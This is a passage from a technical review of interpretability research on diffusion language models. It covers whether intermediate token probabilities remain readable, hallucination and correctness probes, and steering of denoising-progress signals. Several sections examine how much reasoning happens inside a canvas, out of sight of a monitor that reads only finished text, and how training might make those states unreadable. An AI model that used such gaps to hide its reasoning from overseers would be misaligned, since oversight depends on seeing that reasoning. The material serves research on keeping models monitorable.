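Engels and colleagues made that check by removing most of the information in S. At every step and position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. One version kept the 8 most likely tokens, and another kept every token with a probability of at least 0.03, which allows at most 33 tokens and usually far fewer.

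Suppose three tokens at some position have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.05 is spread over thousands of others. The 0.03 filter leaves the first three unchanged. The remaining 0.05 becomes the same faint average of the vocabulary however it was distributed, so any message hidden in it is lost.

The researchers ran the modified model on tests of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. With 8 tokens, or with the 0.03 threshold, it performed as well as the unmodified model. Harsher cuts tended to lower the scores.

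The surviving tokens could still have formed a code that only the model understands, so Engels and colleagues looked at what they were. They used 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and ran all 48 steps on each canvas. Each surviving token went into the first group that fitted:

| Group | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Final | The same token ends up at this position |
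| Adjacent | The same token ends up at most 10 positions away |
| Similar | The token is one of the 50 nearest neighbours, by embedding, of a final token here or nearby |
| Other | None of these |

Under the 0.03 filter, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first three groups rather than "other", even at the first denoising steps. Most of what the model passes on is therefore guesses about the text it is going to write. The top-8 filter left many more tokens in "other", especially late in the run, when one token often has nearly all the probability and the remaining seven are close to arbitrary. The case for readability depends on the 0.03 filter, which both preserved performance and kept mostly recognisable tokens.

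The sorting is loose, though, because ten positions on either side make a window of 21 final tokens, and almost any window of that size will contain a match for a comma or "the". The filter also leaves the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens unchanged, which could carry information that a list of words would not show.

The researchers who measured DiffusionGemma's commitment times in August 2026 found that scores dropped under harsher cuts to the vector because the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer, not because the less likely tokens were essential. They made the sampler gentler by raising the maximum number of steps from 48 to 96, raising the temperatures to between 1.0 and 0.5, and cutting the entropy limit from 0.1 to 0.02 so that fewer tokens entered at a time. This prevented most of the loops, and the model then did nearly as well with only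 the top token at each position.

Loops are a known weakness of decoding in few steps. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the same failure in a version of the model from before the reward-based stage, run with a sampler that allowed only 48 steps. But a gentler sampler also gives the model more passes, and so more chances to put intermediate results into the visible text. The model can do without the lower-ranked tokens on these benchmarks when it runs slowly, but they may still contribute at its normal speed.

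### Readable states and the algorithm behind them

If the text reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next, both states are readable and the model has changed its guess, but the reason for the change is still unknown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this example to distinguish understanding a state from understanding the algorithm that produced it. Engels and colleagues call the first variable transparency and the second algorithmic transparency.

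The order of the text helps readers follow the algorithm in an autoregressive model, but not within a canvas, where any token may have influenced any other. The technical report cites Engels and colleagues to support its statement that self-conditioning preserves "algorithmic transparency", but this goes further than their findings. They present evidence that the states are largely readable, but describe the algorithms as harder to follow than an autoregressive model's.

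Their case studies explain why. In one, they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 3, the predictions were a roughly even mixture of two versions of the response. One had a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and the other had a single-digit answer, with every later word shifted one position to the left. Engels and colleagues call this overlap of whole phrases "sequence smearing". By step 4, the predictions had settled on the single-digit version, with the answer 9. Over the next three steps, the model worked out the square roots of the endpoints and changed the answer to 8, with much higher confidence.

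The change from 9 to 8 is an example of non-chronological reasoning, in which later text alters an earlier word. The count of 9 is correct if the endpoints are included, since 400 is a square. Engels and colleagues treat it as a mistake, but the reasoning may instead have changed how the model interpreted "between". In other runs, the model locked in an early answer before the reasoning had settled, often where a different answer would have shifted all the words after it.

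The model also settles the length of a response before its wording. When Engels and colleagues asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the first step already predicted padding with near certainty at every position after 55, and the finished response had 50 tokens. Summing the probability of a non-padding token over all positions gives an expected length, which stayed close to the true length when they asked for more or fewer sentences.

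Token smearing is the same kind of uncertainty about a single word. Engels and colleagues asked the model for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets. The word "bracket" was certain to appear in the function's description, and for several steps the model spread its probability over a cluster of neighbouring positions before settling where to put it. They saw no smearing when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, where each number follows from the one before by a fixed rule, so the model can't predict a later number until it has the earlier one.

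Engels and colleagues describe intermediate-context reasoning, which would give a monitor that reads only finished text the most trouble. They asked the model to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers and replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". In the Fibonacci sequence itself, 13 would become "1Gold", but the next number is 8 + 13 = 21, so the model still needs the 3. DiffusionGemma often solved the task by first predicting the 3, then working out the later numbers, and only then replacing the digit with "Gold", so the 3 doesn't appear in the final text. The order of the predictions suggests that the later numbers depended on the 3. Removing it midway and checking the later numbers would test this directly. The method sometimes failed, and "Gold" remained the model's second or third guess.

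These are all individual examples, and Engels and colleagues leave open how common such behaviour is. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measures the order of writing in 600 responses. It correlates the step at which the sampler first accepted each token with the token's position, so that 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and −0.04 for JSON, a data format with a rigid structure. The measure is coarse because the sampler often accepted a dozen or more tokens in the same step. Accepted tokens also went back to being noise 7.5 times per response on average, so the order of acceptance gives an incomplete history of the text.

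### Editing the passed probabilities

The August 2026 researchers edited the probabilities of the less likely tokens in S to test whether those tokens have any effect. They asked the model to pick a letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without edits, the model answered G and J. Partway through a run, the researchers added probability to H at the position of the first letter but kept G as the top guess. One step later, the top guess for the second letter switched from J to K, the letter three places after H.

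They also added probability to several letters at once. All the matching answers responded together more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the model can shift several candidates in parallel. Shifting letters along the alphabet may be unusually easy. If the network represents the letters as points on a circle, a shift is a rotation, and rotating a mixture of letters gives the mixture of the rotated letters. The researchers found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value tasks.

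In those experiments, the researchers added the extra probability by hand. To study a case in which the model used a less likely option without this intervention, they asked it for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words come in the same order forwards and backwards. In the first few steps, the leading response was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all," which isn't a palindrome. Meanwhile, the probability of "All for one and one for all," which is a palindrome, grew from almost nothing until it replaced the first sentence. When the researchers removed the second sentence's probability from a certain step onward, the first sentence stayed.

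The palindrome also fills a gap in the case studies, where Engels and colleagues had seen sequence smearing only between versions that differed in spacing. They suspected that the model could hold two sentences with different meanings at once, but had no convincing evidence. Here the model held two such sentences, and keeping only the top token at each position would have discarded the better one. Both sentences consist of ordinary words, so S remained readable in the sense of the earlier tests. But recovering the sentences from S takes more work than reading a list of likely tokens. They differ in five of their seven words, and two options in each of five places allow 32 combinations, only two of which were the model's candidates.

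### Monitoring, and how far the result extends

Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could tell from a response what had influenced it. In some tests, they added a hint to a question and checked whether the monitor could detect that the hint had changed the model's reasoning. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, even though its chains of thought are shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder.

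The comparison left out six of the twelve datasets. On five of them, at least one of the models reacted too little to the changed input, and on the sixth DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The responses also ran over many canvases, with only finished text passing from one canvas to the next. These tests can't rule out that reasoning that fits inside a single canvas is harder to monitor.

S can be read between steps, but Engels and colleagues had little success using the logit lens to read the layers inside a step. They also warn that the readability of S may depend on DiffusionGemma's particular design and training. The formula for S passes all information through token probabilities, whereas some proposed models feed the network's last hidden state directly back in as the next input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect these hidden states to be unreadable if training has shaped them only to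 solve difficult problems.

Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome could have a similar effect on a diffusion model, because it favours any intermediate state that leads to a correct answer. DiffusionGemma's own reward-based stage left S largely readable, but how much more of this training would make S unreadable is an open question. Larger canvases would make the problem worse by allowing more reasoning between one finished text and the next.

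Changing the decoder can also change what is passed on. Shen and colleagues built a decoder that carries S from the early passes into the next canvas. Those passes draw on a current canvas that is still unfinished, so finished text is no longer the only thing that carries over between canvases. The change raised throughput by 16.3% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

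## Probing hidden states for whether the answer will be correct

If a model's hidden states showed early in a run that the answer would be wrong, a program could stop the run and save the remaining steps. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) tested whether a linear probe can make this prediction for LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The probe works moderately well, but much of its success comes from detecting hard questions before the model has written anything.

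### Design and scores

Both models ran 128 denoising steps on four tasks: writing JSON to a given schema, GSM8K, MBPP (Python problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Chiu and Liu labelled each finished response by whether it worked. They recorded the vectors at steps 0, 1, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 127 and trained probes to predict the label.

They divided the response into four equal-length regions and averaged the vectors within each. For every combination of step, layer and region, they compressed the averaged vector from 4,096 numbers (3,584 in Dream) to 64 principal components, the directions in which the examples differ most. They then fitted a logistic regression, training on four fifths of the responses and predicting the remaining fifth. Using regions made little difference, since averaging the whole response into one vector changed the best scores by less than 0.03.

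The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen working response above a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Task | LLaDA, first step | LLaDA, best step | Dream, first step | Dream, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MBPP | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
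| ARC | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Chiu and Liu describe the JSON profile as flat and the others as rising gradually. That fits Dream better than LLaDA, whose best JSON score is 0.07 above its first. The best scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest from many probes (about 900 for LLaDA). When Chiu and Liu chose the layer and region using the training data alone, the AUC fell by 0.01 on average, but by up to 0.07 for Dream on JSON. On GSM8K the largest drop was 0.02, so picking the best probe can't explain the rise there.

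In LLaDA, the best layer was usually between 22 and 28 of 32. In Dream, which has 28 layers, it was between 19 and 23 on GSM8K and ARC and varied more on MBPP. On JSON, Dream's best layer was between 17 and 23 at the first four checkpoints but between 4 and 7 at the last three. This shift appeared only on JSON, where choosing the best layer also inflated the scores most. Output length may contribute to the shift, since a probe for length reached 0.99 on Dream's JSON responses and low layers are still close to the tokens.

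### How much is prompt difficulty

At step 0, the response is all masks, so the first-step probe can use only information about the prompt and the chosen response length. To check this, Chiu and Liu used Dream's parent model, Qwen2.5-7B, which took no part in the diffusion runs. They trained a probe on its vector at the last prompt token to predict whether those runs would succeed. The AUC was 0.74 on JSON, 0.69 on GSM8K, 0.76 on MBPP and 0.67 on ARC. The probe predicted the outcomes about as well as probes trained on the diffusion models' own first-step vectors.

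Prompt difficulty makes up most of the signal. On GSM8K, the AUC of Dream's probe was 0.21 above chance at the first step and 0.32 above at its best, so about two thirds of the signal was present at the first step. Across the eight combinations of model and task, this share ranges from about half (Dream on ARC) to about nine tenths (Dream on JSON). These shares are rough because AUCs aren't additive.

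A probe that measures difficulty can help decide which questions to give up on, but not which of several attempts at the same question to keep. Chiu and Liu tried the second use on JSON, generating responses from different random seeds and choosing among them by probe score, but the gain was 0.0%. They didn't try it on GSM8K, where the signal grows more during denoising and the method would have had a better chance of working.

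The probes still scored 0.53 to 0.58 with shuffled labels. Picking the best of many probes would raise scores slightly above 0.50 like this. Most of the scores with the real labels are far above that range, but Dream's first-step score of 0.61 on ARC is close to it.

### Length and surface features

Failing responses might differ in length from working ones, so Chiu and Liu compared subsets of each with the same distribution of lengths. Dream's best AUC on JSON fell from 0.84 to 0.75 and LLaDA's from 0.85 to 0.81. The drops on GSM8K were 0.02 and 0.04, and there were none on MBPP or ARC. Matching the length of the prompts instead lowered AUC by 0.02 on average.

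They also trained a "shallow" probe on simple features of the finished text: its length, the presence of expected format markers and, for ARC, the chosen letter. On average, it scored 0.12 lower than the hidden-state probe. The gap was widest for Dream on GSM8K, where the shallow probe scored 0.57 and the hidden-state probe 0.82. The shallow probe scored higher only for Dream on ARC, with 0.725 against 0.713. The chosen letter alone scored 0.681 there, since a letter can predict errors if the model picks it too often.

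These controls rule out crude explanations for most tasks. But the shallow probe can't check a sum or follow a program, so its low scores aren't evidence that the hidden states contain more information than the text.

### More visible text

LLaDA and Dream pass only text from one denoising step to the next, so the prompt and the visible tokens at step 64 fully determine the vectors at that step. Any signal gained since step 0 must have come from those tokens. If a half-written solution already contains a wrong sum, any competent reader can predict failure. It is unclear whether the diffusion model's vectors reveal more than such a reader could work out, for example because they already contain good guesses about the masked part.

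There is evidence that more visible text is enough on its own to make vectors easier to read. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gave LLaDA translations with 10%, 50% or 90% of the tokens masked. Probes for major translation errors and for the type of word behind each mask generally worked better when fewer tokens were masked.

Chiu and Liu conclude that the build-up of signal is unique to diffusion models, but their comparison can't establish this. They probed Qwen2.5 only at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. As it writes its answer, its vectors might become just as informative.

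A fairer test would give the prompt and the partial text from each checkpoint to a separate model, such as an autoregressive model fine-tuned to predict correctness. If this model matched the probe at every step, the visible text would be enough to explain the later gain. The diffusion model's vectors would contain information that the separate model had not extracted from the text if the probe remained more accurate. The test should also compare attempts at the same question, because a long or hesitant solution may only indicate a hard prompt.

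*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that send each token through the same layers several times. It used 412 answers that had not stated a result within their first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the classifier did, and across questions the hidden states did not outperform every text-based predictor, so the result can depend on which text-based predictor is used for comparison.

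### Comparing attempts at the same problem

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared only attempts at the same programming problem, to remove the effect of prompt difficulty. For six code diffusion models, they used the difference in mean hidden states between passing and failing programs as the probe direction. The best AUCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82, so these directions distinguish passing attempts from failing ones better than chance.

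In a separate test of DiffuCoder-7B, the model's own confidence, measured by the average entropy of the visible tokens, predicted correctness nearly as well as the probe (0.838 versus 0.842). The probe's lead is negligible, because the test had only 95 attempts at 19 problems and Miglani and colleagues picked the best layer using the same scores.

In Chiu and Liu's experiments, the probe beat a classifier based on entropy and confidence by about 0.1 on average. One likely reason is that they compared responses to different prompts, where a probe can use information about difficulty in the hidden states. Their entropy measure also averaged over all masked positions in each region, including any that would only hold padding.

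Miglani and colleagues read the vectors at the last step, when the program is complete. They also made small changes to working code, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and tested whether the probe could separate variants that still passed from variants that failed. The AUC was 0.670 on 392 variants of MBPP+ solutions and 0.692 on 334 variants of HumanEval+ solutions, so the vectors reflect small differences in meaning. Because the researchers made these edits themselves, the signal can only come from reading the code, which fits the visible-text explanation.

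Adding the probe direction to DiffuCoder's residual stream did not improve its programs. The pass rate was 43.3% without steering and averaged 42.9% with random directions. It fell to 38.8% with steering towards "passing" and to 29.8% with steering towards "failing". In a second experiment on 30 tasks, steering only the masked positions towards "passing" left the number of solved tasks unchanged at 15. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair code, since a wrong loop condition and a missing update need different changes.

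### Stopping runs that will fail

Chiu and Liu simulated a filter that stops a run if the probe's predicted chance of success is below 20% at any of the seven checkpoints. A stopped run produces no output. Stopping at step t saves a fraction 1 − (t + 1)/128 of the run, which is 99.2% at step 0 and 49.2% at step 64.

| Task | LLaDA: compute saved | LLaDA: filter accuracy | Dream: compute saved | Dream: filter accuracy |
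|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 98.4% | 73.5% | 96.7% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | 61.3% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 73.5% |
| MBPP | 95.5% | 66.5% | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| ARC | 82.9% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 75.9% |

Filter accuracy is the share of responses that the filter classified correctly. On ARC, always predicting the more common outcome would be right at least 74% of the time, so the filter improves on this by at most about six percentage points for LLaDA and two for Dream. On MBPP, it misclassifies about a third of LLaDA's responses.

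The reported savings are more likely averages over failing or stopped runs than shares of all computation. This would fit the paper's summary, where they are shares of "wasted compute". At a looser threshold, LLaDA's figure for JSON is 99.2%, exactly the saving from stopping at step 0. If this were a share of all computation, the filter would have stopped every run immediately, including the successful ones.

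Even on that reading, the savings are an upper bound. Chiu and Liu applied the filter to recorded runs from the same tasks that supplied the probe's labels. Their calculation doesn't subtract anything for correct answers that the filter discards or for the computation needed to generate another answer. Much of the early signal is prompt difficulty, so a second attempt at the same prompt would probably trigger the filter again.

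### Detecting hallucinations from the denoising trace

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Guo and Tan found that diffusion models hallucinate more often than comparable autoregressive ones. On short factual questions, Dream's base model had a hallucination rate of 92.5%, compared with 89.1% for Qwen2.5. LLaDA's base model had a rate of 95.1%, compared with 85.9% for LLaMA-3-8B. Several groups have built hallucination detectors that use the denoising trace, mainly the entropy of the prediction at each position and step. Four of them report results on the same question-answering datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA.

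| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | Average AUC, LLaDA | Average AUC, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet (2025) | yes | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD (March 2026) | yes | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| TRE (July 2026) | no | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DeMTS (August 2026) | yes | 0.873 | 0.874 |

TraceDet, the earliest method, picks out a few informative steps. Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that padding obscures much of the signal in short answers. Their method, *DynHD*, drops padding positions and records the mean entropy, the maximum entropy and the mean of the highest entropy values at each step. A small network trained only on correct answers predicts how these values should develop for a given question, and the detector looks for deviations from that prediction. Without the padding filter, the AUC for LLaDA on TriviaQA with 128-token responses fell from 0.866 to 0.748.

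Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use a formula in place of a trained detector:

TRE = Σₜ (t/T) · Σᵢ Hₜ(i)

The inner sum covers only the tokens that the program reveals at step t, Hₜ(i) is the entropy of the prediction for token i, and T is the number of steps. If a program reveals four tokens one at a time, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.6, the score is 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.075 + 1.6 = 1.8, and nearly all of it comes from the last token.

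Weng and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the choice of tokens matters more than the late steps they emphasize. On TriviaQA with LLaDA, averaging the revealed tokens' entropies without extra weight for late steps gave an AUC of 0.811, against 0.822 for the full formula. Using the late-step entropy of all tokens gave 0.640. Decoding rules that reveal confident tokens first also leave uncertain ones until the end by design.

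Their examples of late, uncertain tokens include garbled names such as "Kykonos". Guo and Tan classified 60% of the broken outputs they annotated from LLaDA, and 44% of those from Dream, as incompletely denoised. Entropy may therefore be partly detecting damaged text, which a reader could spot without looking at the trace.

*DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best average scores. Its detector keeps the entropy at every position and step, sorts positions into learned groups with the help of the model's contextual vectors, and models how the groups develop together. When the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its average AUC dropped to 0.735. DynHD dropped to 0.729 in the same kind of test. TRE's formula needs no training data, and its averages of 0.827 and 0.811 are higher than both. Much of what the trained detectors learn therefore seems specific to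 their training dataset.

The ranking is also less certain than the table suggests. Qian and colleagues tested on 300 answers per setting, so an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 if the classes are balanced. DeMTS and DynHD used different language models to label the answers but report identical scores for TraceDet, so at least one group probably copied these scores instead of measuring them again.

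It is also unclear how much using the whole trace improves on using a single step. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) built graphs of which tokens attend to which and tracked them through denoising. On LLaDA, detectors that used only one step had average AUCs of 0.61 at the start, 0.66 halfway and 0.64 at the end. The version that combined several steps reached 0.68.

*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between text and hidden states. Zhao et al. recorded hidden-state vectors from the last eight passes and trained a selector to choose 16 combinations of step and layer. They then gave a Qwen2.5-7B verifier the selected vectors, the question and the finished answer. As a control, they trained the same verifier on the text alone. Adding the vectors raised the AUC in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 on average. For Dream on TriviaQA, the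 AUC was 0.848 with only the hidden states, 0.885 with only the text and 0.924 with both.

The text alone was thus a better source than the hidden states alone, but the hidden states added information that this verifier did not extract from the text. The gain was measured in single training runs, and another copy of Qwen2.5-7B supplied most of the labels. Because the vectors come from the last eight passes, the result doesn't show how early a failure becomes predictable.

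The same experiments also cast doubt on the common claim that traces beat methods based on hidden states alone. Zhao and colleagues tested CCS, an older method that looks for a "truth" direction in hidden states, with Dream on TriviaQA. CCS scored 0.888, ahead of TraceDet's 0.834. Qian and colleagues reported CCS scores between 0.50 and 0.57 for the same model and dataset. The two groups used different response lengths and labels, and may also have implemented CCS differently.

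## How the models represent their own denoising progress

A probe for correctness can succeed partly by detecting hard prompts. Denoising progress can be a confound too, because hidden states carry information about it and it changes at every step, whatever the text is about. A probe or steering vector can therefore capture progress along with the property it is meant to capture.

LLaDA and Dream don't receive the current step number, so users can choose any number of steps after training, as *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out. The models could still infer their progress by counting masks, a possibility *DiffusionBERT* (2022) noted in an early attempt to turn a masked language model into a diffusion model.

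*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how precisely the number of masks in a text indicates its noise level. For a text of L tokens, the variance of the noise level given the number of masks is at most 1 / (4(L + 2)). With 1,024 tokens, the standard deviation is at most 1.6 percentage points. It is less clear whether a trained network computes the share of masks internally, and whether its predictions depend on that share.

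### Reading progress from a single vector

Rulli and colleagues studied this in Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further training on preferences between responses. They defined progress as the share of the response that is already unmasked:

τ = 1 − (number of masks / response length)

A 256-token response with 64 masks left has τ = 0.75. For each layer, they trained a five-layer neural network to predict τ from the vector of a single token. The training set had 300 examples, and they varied the response length and the number of steps so that the probe could not rely on fixed settings. They scored the probes with

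R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of τ)

which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. In LLaDA, R² was above 0.5 at every layer, and Dream gave similar results. If all values of τ are equally common, an R² of 0.5 means a typical error of about 0.20. A probe at that level can separate early states from late ones but can't identify the step.

Linear probes also did well in the early and middle layers. In the last layers of both models, they did no better than guessing the average. The nonlinear probes still recovered some information there.

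These scores are weak evidence that the models use the information. Suppose one attention head spreads its attention evenly over the response, and reads a vector m from each mask and roughly a vector v from each visible token. Its output is then

(1 − τ) · m + τ · v

which contains τ in a form that even a linear probe could read. Attention can produce such averages whether or not any later layer needs them. Probing a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the architecture alone.

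### Steering towards another point in the run

To change the signal, Rulli and colleagues sorted the vectors at response positions into 100 bins by progress and averaged each bin at each layer. This gave 3,200 mean vectors for LLaDA and 2,800 for Dream. When they ran the existing probes on these means, the predictions correlated with bin number at 0.976 for LLaDA and 0.962 for Dream.

They then steered by subtracting the mean of the current bin t and adding the mean of a target bin t̂ at every token:

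h′ = h − μ(t) + μ(t̂)

In this example with illustrative figures, each vector has two numbers, a run is 20% complete, and the target is 80%.

| Vector | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Token's vector h | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Mean of bin 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean of bin 80 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Steered vector h′ | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The original vector differs from the mean of bin 20 by 0.5 and −1.1, and the steered vector differs from the mean of bin 80 by the same amounts. Steering replaces the bin's mean but keeps the token's difference from it. As a control, the researchers drew random vectors that followed the natural spread of activations at that step and layer, then rescaled them to the length of the steering change (about 2.01 in the example).

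The effects were strongest in late layers. At layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream, steering towards a later step raised the model's confidence and lowered the entropy of its predictions. Steering towards an earlier step did the opposite. Rulli and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows with their difference. The divergence rose roughly in proportion to the distance between the current and target bins. Random vectors caused about half as much divergence and no coherent trend in confidence or entropy. A factor of two is modest, so the consistent direction of the effects is better evidence that the steering vectors have a specific effect. The pattern was the same for responses of 64 and 128 tokens.

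This effect has at least two possible explanations that don't assume the model uses an internal estimate of progress. One is that layer 29 is close to the output. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to LLaDA and found that early layers had little direct ability to predict tokens, while late layers had much more. Predictions become more confident as a run goes on, so the average late-step vector probably contains whatever makes the output confident. Adding it near the output could then raise confidence directly.

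The other concerns what the bins contain. Two studies of how to run these models at lower numerical precision found that masked and unmasked tokens have clearly different activations: Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *FreeAct*, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-Quant*. Rulli and colleagues pooled both kinds of position in each bin. If m is the mean at masked positions and u the mean at unmasked ones, the bin mean is

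μ(t) = (1 − τ) · m + τ · u

Even if m and u never changed, the bin mean would move steadily from m to u during a run. Steering towards a later step would then make every vector more like a visible token's. This alone might raise confidence, because Zhong and colleagues found that final tokens are easier to read at visible positions than at masked ones.

The changing mix of masked and unmasked positions can't explain all of these results, because probes trained only on masked positions also recovered τ, and Yan and colleagues found that the activations change over the denoising steps. Computing separate mean activations for masked and unmasked positions, and steering each with its own mean, would show how much of the steering effect remains once the mix is controlled for.

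### Effects on the finished answers

Rulli and colleagues also tested whether steering changed the models' scores on GSM8K, HumanEval and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer). All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | No steering | Target 1 | Target 25 | Target 50 | Target 75 | Target 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.3 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 81.0 |
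| LLaDA, HumanEval | 44.5 | 41.6 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA, StrategyQA | 69.5 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 68.8 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 23.1 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 35.0 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| Dream, StrategyQA | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

LLaDA lost at most 3.3 points on GSM8K, even when steered toward a target far from its true progress. It can evidently solve these problems without an accurate progress signal at layer 29. This may be because confidence-based decoding depends on how positions rank by confidence. If steering raises confidence by a similar amount everywhere, the decoder still picks mostly the same tokens.

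Steering towards bin 100 cut Dream's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 23.1%. Rulli and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that this happened because the steering made the model place end-of-sequence tokens early in the run and near the start of the response. Dream has learned to keep predicting this token once it has appeared, so the rest of the response filled up with padding. The steering vector therefore represents progress but also favours tokens typical of a nearly finished response. Rulli and colleagues draw the same conclusion but leave a quantitative analysis for later work.

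### Why changes in early layers fade

In shallow layers, steering with the mean vectors had about the same effect as steering with random ones. To find out why, Rulli and colleagues steered LLaDA at layer 6 and compared their probes' estimates of progress at each later layer with those from an unsteered run. The two sets of estimates grew closer with depth, and for most targets they were nearly identical in the final layers.

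Bin 100 was the exception. When the researchers steered towards it early in a run, the difference persisted up to layer 31, but late in a run it disappeared within a few layers. This is partly because the change itself gets smaller as the run nears completion and the current mean gets closer to the mean of bin 100.

Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model recomputes the signal several times, which corrects the disturbance. This is plausible because shifting every vector by the same amount doesn't erase the difference between a mask and a word, so later attention layers can count the masks again. They also found that the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer represent progress in nearly opposite directions, which they suggest may help with the correction.

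The change could also fade without any correction. In many transformers, the vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so an addition that is large at layer 6 may be small compared with the vectors at layer 29, and the probes would then detect less of it. One could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether the updates from later layers point against the added vector.

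Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence that LLaDA tolerates disturbances in general. On ten GSM8K problems, removing a single block lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 60.9% on average across the model's 32 blocks, while removing the first four together lowered it to zero. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that later layers can compensate for modest damage and that the early layers are essential. A null result from steering at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that the layer lacks the information, and it may not carry over to steering for concepts or refusal.

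### The shape of the signal

Rulli and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 100 mean vectors at each layer, which have thousands of dimensions, and found that the first component often captured more than 90% of the variance. Plotted on the first two components, the means form a curve like a parabola, ordered from the start of the run to the end. After rescaling, the curve has nearly the same shape in every layer.

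The shape is less surprising given that principal component analysis often turns a smooth, gradual change into an arch. The first component follows the overall trend, and the second separates the middle from the two ends. The changing mix of masked and unmasked positions would also put most of the variance on one component, because it moves the mean along a straight line. The bend must then come from changes within the masked and unmasked groups.

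A steering test gives more information than the plot. The researchers split each steering change Δ = μ(t̂) − μ(t) into the part along the first k components and the part at right angles to them. They then rescaled both parts to the full length of Δ:

Δ∥ = PΔ · ‖Δ‖ / ‖PΔ‖

Δ⊥ = (Δ − PΔ) · ‖Δ‖ / ‖Δ − PΔ‖

Here P projects a vector onto the chosen components, and the bars denote length. If Δ has length 10 and its part inside has length 9.9, the part outside has length 1.4. The rescaling makes the outside part about seven times as long. Without this step, it might fail just because it is small.

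Steering with one component had roughly the same effect as steering with the full change, and steering with two matched it closely. The part outside the first two components had weak and incoherent effects despite its extra length. So one or two directions per layer account for nearly all of the effect of this kind of steering. The test can't determine whether those directions represent progress, confidence or the difference between masked and visible tokens, because all three would lie largely along them.

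The directions also differ between layers, more in some models than in others. In LLaDA, they are similar in most layers except the last. In Dream, they fall into three groups, at layers 1–6, 7–20 and 21–27, with much less similarity between groups than within them. A progress direction from layer 5 of Dream would therefore be a poor substitute for the one from layer 25.

### Matching contrasts by step

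If the average vector changes during a run, a difference in means can pick up the stage of denoising along with the concept it is supposed to isolate. Suppose a concept adds the direction c to every vector, and a researcher collects examples with the concept at progress a and examples without it at progress b. The difference in means is then

d = c + μ(a) − μ(b)

If c is (0, 1), a is at 80% and b is at 20%, the means from the earlier example give d = (2.0, 1.2). The larger part of d comes from the stage, and steering with d would also change the model's confidence. In Dream, this steering might end the response early. If both groups have the same distribution of progress, the extra term cancels out.

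Such a mismatch can arise unintentionally. Step 32 is halfway through a 64-step run but only an eighth of the way through a 256-step run, so matching by step number is not enough when run lengths differ. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes similar mismatches between sets of prompts for autoregressive models.

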